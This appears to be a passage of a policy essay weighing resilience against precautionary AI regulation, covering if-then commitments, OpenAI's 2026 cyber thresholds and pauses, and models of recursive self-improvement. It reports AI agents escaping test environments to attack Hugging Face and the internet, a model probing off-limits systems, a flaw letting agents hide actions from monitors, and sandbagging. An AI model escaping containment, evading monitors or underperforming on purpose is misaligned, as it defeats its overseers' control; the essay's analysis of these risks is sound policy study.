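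The comparison with encryption fits AI that finds flaws in software, because the people who maintain software need the same ability as the people who attack it. It fits less well for AI that could help someone make a pathogen, since hospitals would gain little protection from everyone having such help. The government also reversed its mistake on encryption, which is some comfort to anyone who fears that controls adopted too early would be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that encryption was one technology, whereas AI keeps improving and each advance would bring a demand for more control.

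Narayanan and Kapoor's second criterion, about who bears the burden, fits misuse better than accidents. A company is at most indirectly responsible if a criminal uses its model to rob a bank, but it is hard to think of anyone more responsible than the company if its own agents escape from a test and attack someone. A law limiting how companies use unreleased AI for their own research would be precautionary, but it would burden the companies creating the risk, and a legislature could pass it in the ordinary way. On Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, it would need less justification than a ban on open weights imposed by decree.

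### Defending against hackers and pathogens

Cybersecurity is the best precedent for resilience. When worms began spreading across the internet and causing billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their operating systems and got better at distributing fixes. They also tested software with fuzzers, programs that feed it huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and that anyone could download them. On balance, the tools helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

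For biological attacks, they again propose defenses outside the AI model, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps before attackers do. These steps would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

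Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI may again upset the balance between attack and defence, as happened when 15-year-olds could, for a while, bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also concede that attackers don't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. This matters more than they acknowledge, because the defenders they worry about are schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which adopt new technology slowly. The slow diffusion that delays economic upheaval therefore also helps attackers.

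That is why they see some value in buying time. Good pre-release evaluations could let defenders prepare for a new capability before everyone has it, and restricting access might help in the short run. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has developed this idea further.

### Using the time that restriction buys

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government that wants to watch the frontier can focus on a few very large data centres. But the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

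A terrorist needs only a model good enough to help engineer smallpox, not the best one available. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent attempt to restrict a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective over time.

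She calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to build defences. They could train the companies that run power grids, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens. She still sees some use for restriction, which could lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread. Forecasting the capability earlier could also lengthen it.

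The arithmetic is simple. Let F be the time between a clear forecast of a capability and its first appearance, and G the time between its first appearance and its spread to almost anyone who wants it. With L again as the time it takes to put a response in place, the defences are ready if

L ≤ F + G.

Suppose hospitals need three years to rebuild their computer networks, and a new hacking ability spreads 18 months after a leading company first achieves it. For the hospitals to be ready in time, somebody would have to forecast the ability and persuade them to start work at least 18 months before it existed. A sudden transition would leave little time between the forecast and the ability's arrival. If the transition were also unannounced, outsiders might learn of the ability only when the company released it, and would also lose part of the 18 months before it spread.

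Toner admits that her strategy might fail if AI progresses very fast. She would not be optimistic about our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. Societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than people.

### Seeking evidence before restricting

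If restrictions should follow evidence, someone has to produce that evidence, and AI companies hold much of it. In July 2025, Narayanan and other AI and policy researchers proposed ways for governments to speed up its production. They want companies to test models before release with the help of outsiders, and to disclose whether they paid the testers or could stop them from publishing bad results. They want companies to disclose more about their safety practices to the public, and they want a system for reporting harm after release like the one the United States has for cyberattacks. They also want the law to protect researchers who test a model's safeguards in good faith by trying to break them. Many companies' terms of service forbid such testing, so researchers who try it risk a ban or legal action.

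Much of this overlaps with the documentation duties that Casper and colleagues favour, so people who disagree sharply about pausing AI could vote for much the same transparency bill.

The group also suggests judging AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. This sensibly guards against blaming AI for old problems, but it is less useful for loss of control, because there is no older tool to compare AI with. Choosing a standard of evidence is also difficult. Health policy relies largely on clinical trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theoretical forecasts. Nobody can run a trial of an intelligence explosion, so a government that insisted on the medical standard would rule out preparing for one before examining any evidence.

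Acting on "demonstrated harm" also requires choosing which harms count. In 2025 the International AI Safety Report listed scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations among the harms that AI was already causing. It found only partial evidence for AI-enabled biological attacks and for loss of control. The Hugging Face incident followed a year later. Someone who wants to wait for demonstrated harm could say that the incident is the demonstration, or that it demonstrates only a small harm and we should wait for a larger one. The principle is compatible with both positions, and the choice between them matters a great deal if the transition is sudden.

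### Defences that are slower than the threat

The main objection to resilience is that it also takes years to build. A company can copy a new AI model in minutes, but replacing the computers in a country's hospitals or vaccinating its population takes much longer. A strategy that relies on recovery could therefore fail because it is too slow, as could a statute that takes three years to pass.

One reply is to start immediately, since most of these defences are worth having anyway. This is convincing when people can do the slow work before they know what the threat will be. A government can stockpile masks, screen DNA orders and pay for spare vaccine factories without knowing which pathogen it will face, but it cannot finish a vaccine against a pathogen that does not exist yet. Toner prefers broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine as a way to do more of the work in advance, but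 nobody can be sure they will work against a new pathogen.

Another reply is that defenders will have AI too. They can use it to look for flaws in software, and it may speed up drug design, but it helps much less with the parts of defense that depend on construction, factories and nurses. Defenders also need access to it, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor distrust nonproliferation.

Spending on defences before an attack has happened is a kind of precaution, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience includes action taken before harm occurs. They differ from advocates of a slowdown mainly in who should carry the burden. They would sooner have the public pay for stronger defences than have developers accept limits. The public has been slow to pay. They blame this partly on the American government, where too many people can block a decision, which makes presidential orders look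 easier than legislation and funding. The same obstacle is a reason to expect governments to keep neglecting resilience.

Countries may have a selfish reason to limit the damage AI causes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents could become a normal part of economic life because companies are adding unpredictable agents to already complicated systems. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only one in five companies had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. If such incidents do become normal, a country that reached advanced AI late but limited the damage might do better over time than the country that got there first. Unlike slowing down alone, this would give each country a reason to act whatever its rivals did. But Jackson's argument concerns futures between abundance and extinction, and endurance doesn't help a country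 that cannot recover from its first large accident.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The most detailed answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. It argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious. Individual doctors have moved faster than their hospitals, and in one survey 76 percent of them had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These figures show that people will try AI quickly, often without permission, but not that hospitals or law firms have become much more productive, so the lesson of the electric factories largely stands.

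The group has a stronger point about AI companies. These companies face little regulation, know how to use their own systems and already do so. If AI can accelerate its own development, it can do so inside these companies before the rest of the economy adopts it. The AI Futures Project expected this self-acceleration to begin within two to ten years. This part of the dispute matters most for an unannounced transition, and adoption by ordinary businesses has almost no bearing on it.

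They also object to discounting a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user) as "speculative". In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between people who extrapolated the new coronavirus's exponential growth and people who expected the growth to stop because the world seldom changes quickly, even if they couldn't say exactly why it would. The AI Futures Project argues that the right response was to act on the best available model instead of waiting for certainty. The example shows that a danger can be real before it is proven, but one well-chosen example can't show how often such alarms are right. The group itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a false alarm.

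Several of the remaining questions depend only on how fast AI changes the world, so better evidence about speed would move a reasonable person a long way towards one side or the other. If the change takes decades, hospitals can repair their networks, regulators can learn from early accidents and Toner's buffers will usually be long enough. If most of it happens within a year or two, much of that work will be unfinished. The AI Futures Project argues that even a slow timetable would not excuse delay. It compares AI to climate change and antibiotic resistance, where earlier generations had decades to act and wasted them.

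Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same timetable. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them, so they expect audits, monitoring and limits on access to keep it under control. The AI Futures Project thinks such controls will work only while AI remains close to human ability. Beyond that point, the defenders' own AI might be misaligned too, and the group imagines American and Chinese systems striking a deal instead of defending their countries. Extra years would help only if researchers used them to learn how to make such systems trustworthy.

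The two sides also disagree about power. Narayanan and Kapoor fear what a few companies or governments would do with exclusive control of AI, and they think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. The AI Futures Project shares some of these concerns and calls its opponents perhaps "75% allies". Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it supports transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. But it also wants governments to restrain the leading companies, or agree with other countries to slow down, before the question of misalignment is settled.

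## The case for commitments that take effect when a threshold is crossed

People who disagree about whether AI is about to become dangerous may still agree on what to do if it does. If-then commitments are meant to use that agreement by imposing most of their burden only if a stated capability appears. Someone who expects the capability next year can support the commitment because it should bring strong safeguards soon, and someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, can support it because until then it requires little more than running tests.

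Holden Karnofsky gave the standard account in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, under the name "responsible scaling policies", and he credits the term "if-then commitments" to another paper. By the time he wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind. That December, Karnofsky (2024) reported significant interest from governments as well as companies.

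### From a named capability to a named response

Karnofsky gives the example of an AI model that could act as an expert adviser to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer must first define the capability, which Karnofsky calls the tripwire, precisely enough to test for it. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, and that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. These numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but they are easier to test against than the word "dangerous".

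The developer then chooses a test. The ideal experiment would give such people basic equipment and the model, then count how many more of them built a weapon than in a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Volunteers could attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. A human expert could stand in for the AI in a chat channel, which would show where novices most need help. The cheapest and most common method is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is much easier than coaching a novice through months of laboratory work, so a poor score is good evidence that the model lacks the capability, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model has it.

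For this reason, the developer sets the trigger below the danger level and acts when tests suggest that the capability is fairly near, without waiting until the model clearly has it. Karnofsky calls the gap between the trigger and the danger level a buffer.

In his example, the developer must respond by offering the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting weapons advice, and storing it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both must not release or even keep the model, which probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

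Finally, somebody has to verify that the company ran the tests properly, read the results fairly and put the protections in place. Karnofsky expected voluntary promises to come first, then industry standards and outside auditors, and then regulation, perhaps within about two years. He did not think voluntary promises would stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also warned against assuming that the method would be ready if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years.

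### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

The best-documented case is OpenAI's handling of hacking ability, for which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. High requires security controls, as well as safeguards before release. Critical also requires safeguards during development, and until OpenAI has specified adequate ones, the written response is to "halt further development".

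OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass all three of the company's tests: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on flawed web applications, and longer operations against a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated network had no active defenders. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. On two of the three tests, the model did little or no better than its predecessor, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. Little changed for most customers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automated monitors to send suspicious traffic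 to a less capable model.

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This time the changes affected OpenAI's own research. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would have government agencies test the model.

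By 1 September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, the highest level on its scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests led by experts, the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI still judged its safeguards good enough for release. It restricted advanced hacking work to a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders later. The Critical rating therefore delayed parts of the release and limited what most people could do with the model, but it did not keep the model from the public.

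OpenAI twice acted on a danger it had not proved, somewhat to its own disadvantage. It is much less clear whether it kept its written promise to halt. On the same day, it announced stricter controls and paused the work that fell short of them, so one can argue that a general halt was never due. The promise is worded too loosely to settle this. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objected that the 2025 version doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so isn't much of a commitment. ailabwatch also noted that OpenAI had not yet decided how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

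OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026. OpenAI was therefore deciding much of its response after the trigger, which lost some of the time that an if-then commitment is supposed to save.

### Promises under pressure

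Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. The policy committed the company to pause deployment and development as needed to keep its safeguards ahead of its models. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

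Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper had similarly suggested that early voluntary commitments could contain an "escape clause", releasing a developer if someone who was not keeping to such commitments came close to building a more capable model. Such a clause makes sense for each company individually. But if all the leading companies have one and none is far ahead, the commitments oblige nobody to stop when stopping matters most.

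Companies did pause in 2026, though mostly for other reasons. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately suspended the use of its frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet, then restored this work in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) and OpenAI's September account both link the two-week pause to the incident. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes that delay to both the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating.

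Only the 7 August pause clearly followed a written threshold. It applied to Astra work that did not meet the new security rules. Much of that work was still suspended on 18 August, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Another incident caused the next pause. On 20 September a model exploited a configuration error to get out of its closed training environment and onto the internet. OpenAI stopped frontier training and resumed it on 1 October, after 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents attack its defences, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives this as an example of needing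 more time to meet its safety standards.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said this decision was unrelated to any security incident. That rules out one explanation but does not show that a written threshold triggered the decision.

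These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop expensive work and restart it without collapsing. They are weaker evidence for if-then commitments, because they were triggered by incidents. An incident is a bad trigger because the company stops only after something has gone wrong, and the next accident may be larger than the one at Hugging Face. The pauses were also short, and a company that stops for two weeks to repair its network has not shown that it would stop for a year.

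### The time between the alarm and the danger

A trigger is useful only if there is enough time between crossing it and reaching the danger. Let B be that time, T the time a company needs to test its model and interpret the results, and R the time it needs to put the response in place. The commitment works if

T + R ≤ B.

Suppose a company sets its trigger a year of ordinary progress below the danger. It tests every two months, takes a month to interpret the results, and needs six months to improve its security. That adds up to at most nine months, which leaves at least three to spare. If AI research speeds up fivefold, the year shrinks to about ten weeks, but the security work still takes six months. To be safe at that speed, the company would need to set its trigger 45 months of ordinary progress below the danger. If the danger is less than 45 months away at the ordinary pace, AI has already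 passed that trigger and the company must act today. For someone who takes a fivefold acceleration seriously, the middle position therefore becomes precaution in advance.

The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's own definition of Critical capability in AI self-improvement. A model qualifies if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI calls the second condition a lagging indicator. If "several months" means four, the company would have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting it. The first condition might give an earlier warning, but people could argue for a long time about whether a model was superhuman at research. The lower threshold, High, requires only better security. Under the policy as written, OpenAI's response to an intelligence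 explosion could therefore begin well after the explosion had started.

The best reply is that stopping takes much less time than building. OpenAI's monitoring rules, in place since the summer, are a small example. Automated monitors watch its stronger models when they are trained or tested with tools, and the most serious alarms page the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A response that fast makes R close to zero. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors, and the company pays that whether or not the danger ever appears. A halt also only gives people more time, and it does not address Christiano's worry about theft.

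*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises a different problem with timing. Someone writing triggers in 2020 might well have promised to pause if an AI model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should honour the commitments they would have made then, and pause. That goes too far, because a trigger from 2020 would have been a guess based on little evidence, and people should be free to correct bad guesses. But the complaint about moving thresholds is fair. A company could answer it by publishing any change to a threshold, with reasons, well before one of its models approaches it.

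### What the tests can miss

A model that fails a test may still have the capability. It might do better with different instructions, more tools or further training, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests can also overstate a capability. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that came to light more recently.

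In February and August, when tests could not settle whether a threshold had been crossed, OpenAI acted as if it had. This is probably the most valuable feature of its 2026 practice, because it changes the company's incentives. A company that must act only on proof gains by testing lightly, but weak tests cost it money if it must act on whatever it cannot rule out. Karnofsky concedes that nobody will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability, so someone still has to judge how much doubt should trigger action.

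Testing models against thresholds doesn't help with dangers that have no threshold or that appear below one. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, so all the models involved were below the level at which the framework requires full safeguards during development. When OpenAI later simulated the conditions of the incident without its usual production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, tried to get into off-limits systems in 56 percent of the tests. Capability thresholds measure what a model can do on request, but the problem here was that models did things nobody had asked them to do.

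### Who decides that the line has been crossed

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. All of these people work for or govern the company that would bear the cost of a pause. Their decisions on cybersecurity this year went against its short-term commercial interest, so self-judgement has some value. But the public cannot see how they handled the close calls they never announced.

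Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses that insiders missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review by two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

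On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements to bring in evaluators from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are better than one might expect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

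thezvi approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of access similar to an employee's. He seems to be right, since OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The decision to continue training also stays with OpenAI.

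OpenAI connects these agreements with the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interprets the connection as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. The four agreements are the accord's most concrete publicly known result, but the accord deserves only part of the credit because Altman had made his stronger promise 17 days before the signing.

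Laws could give such promises more force. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers models the company has released, but covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. The framework might therefore not cover much of an unannounced transition. Shortly before OpenAI announced the four agreements, California sued the company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet, but a lawsuit can reveal internal records that a voluntary promise would leave undisclosed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that Amodei intends the legislation he has proposed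 as a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption, which would override the states' own rules.

Safety cases would change the procedure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation, nuclear power and other industries already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and described full safety cases as an aspiration. By late October, OpenAI said it was using safety cases to decide whether frontier training could proceed securely, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). In November it added that a model needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

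With a threshold, training continues until a test raises an alarm, whereas a safety case requires the company to argue that training is safe before it proceeds. This requirement is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, and it can cover dangers for which nobody wrote a threshold. It also works better than a threshold when progress is fast, because a delay in gathering evidence delays the training too. For now, OpenAI both makes the argument and judges it. Unless somebody outside the company can reject a safety case, a company in a hurry could treat it as a formality.

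### Rivals who have made no promise

A company that keeps its own commitments still cannot bind its competitors. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are much stricter than a general right to continue when competitors are close. Safeguards could still decline slowly if each company stays only slightly more protective than the worst.

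*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests making the commitment international. Countries would agree in advance on what to do if an AI system showed certain red-line capabilities, and each would then have an interest in checking on the others. A critical response asks how they would check, and whether the plan is to "race to the brink" and hope they can stop there. The treaty would at least remove a country's fear that others will continue development if it stops, which is one reason to keep developing. It would do nothing about the shortage of time, and negotiators would need to finish it before the acceleration began.

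OpenAI has proposed something similar for companies. InfoCom reports that by the beginning of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit, and could raise the limits as confidence in safety methods grew. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

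The proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

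## Would there be warning? Evidence on speed and visibility

A warning about a sudden transition is useful only if it comes early enough to act on and reaches someone outside the AI companies. Its timing depends on how fast AI could speed up its own development. The evidence on that comes mostly from economic models, since no field of research has ever fully automated itself. Whether outsiders would hear the warning depends on disclosure rules and on how closely developers watch their own systems, which several accidents tested in 2026.

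### How AI research could accelerate itself

Chan and colleagues describe the process with an equation that economists use for innovation in general. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. When β is above zero, the same number of researchers improves software by a smaller percentage each year.

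While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI did all of it, better software would itself supply more research labour, because the same chips could run more AI researchers, or better ones. Chan and colleagues therefore make E proportional to A. The percentage growth rate of software quality is then proportional to

A^(λ−β),

so progress speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β. They express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the research, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate. If r is below 1, progress gradually fades even though AI is doing all the work. I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s left this possibility out, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026),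 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These are averages of central estimates for three subfields of AI research by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The next takes 3.4 months, and the one after that 2.6. Growth is ten times faster after about eight and a half doublings, and nine doublings take

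4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Seventeen months gives less warning than it seems to, because much of the acceleration comes near the end. After a year, progress would be only about three times as fast as today. It would reach ten times today's pace less than five months later, and the same series adds up to infinite progress at about 19 months. Infinite progress is impossible, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such equations break down in the limit. Still, an observer who waited for the pace to triple before starting to draft a law would have very little time left.

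The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, which it does not yet do, so any signs that appear during partial automation would add to the warning. But the calculation leaves out the size of the workforce that would suddenly become available. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day, and that a day of expert research takes about 500,000. That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. If even a small fraction of them were useful, progress might jump as soon as automation was complete.

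The value of r is very uncertain. The 90 percent credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress would slow. With r at 0.73 and β unchanged, each doubling would take about 21 percent longer than the last, and nine doublings would take about eight years. The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, rule out values above 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Capping λ at 1 while keeping the same r would put the tenfold point at about 23 months. This correction would matter little to a government, but the difference between 17 months and eight years would matter much more.

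### Reasons to expect a slower acceleration

The data used to estimate r come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some software advances pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains with a great deal of computing power but fairly small gains without it. Estimates of r may therefore attribute some progress to research when it also required more chips, and r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which makes them too low.

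Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the resources of AI laboratories rather than the number of people publishing in a field. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power about two thirds of the weight in research, so multiplying the researchers without adding chips achieves much less. Allowing for this cuts r by about a factor of three, to below 1. The choice between two defensible measures of research effort can therefore determine whether the equation predicts an explosion.

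Whitfill and Wu studied whether research labour can replace computing power. If clever researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments, an AI workforce could keep speeding up research with the chips it has. If every promising idea needs a large experiment, most of the new researchers would be waiting for computing power. Using figures on wages, chip prices, staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one input with the other when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are good substitutes and a software explosion is plausible. If it is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

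The estimate was 2.58 using raw computing power, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive.

Neither result is strong evidence, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. The exact share would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

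Some steps also take time no matter how good the researcher is. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but at ten times today's pace, software quality would double about every two weeks. To keep up that pace, AI researchers would need to make most of their gains without retraining from scratch, or make training much faster. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

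Luuk (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. In Luuk's simulations, an AI makes discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. Greater intelligence improves the choice of hypothesis but does not shorten the tests, so a system that deliberately picks the best hypothesis nine times as often as another finishes at most nine times as fast. When each test took 100 times as long, to represent physical experiments, even a system that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 for digital tests.

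That gap mostly restates the assumption about how long tests take, so it isn't evidence about whether a cleverer system would find shorter ones. Luuk also concedes that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. The argument is better evidence about what happens after an acceleration. Slow experiments would leave more time to respond if the first serious harm required inventing a new weapon, but hardly any extra time if the harm came from hacking.

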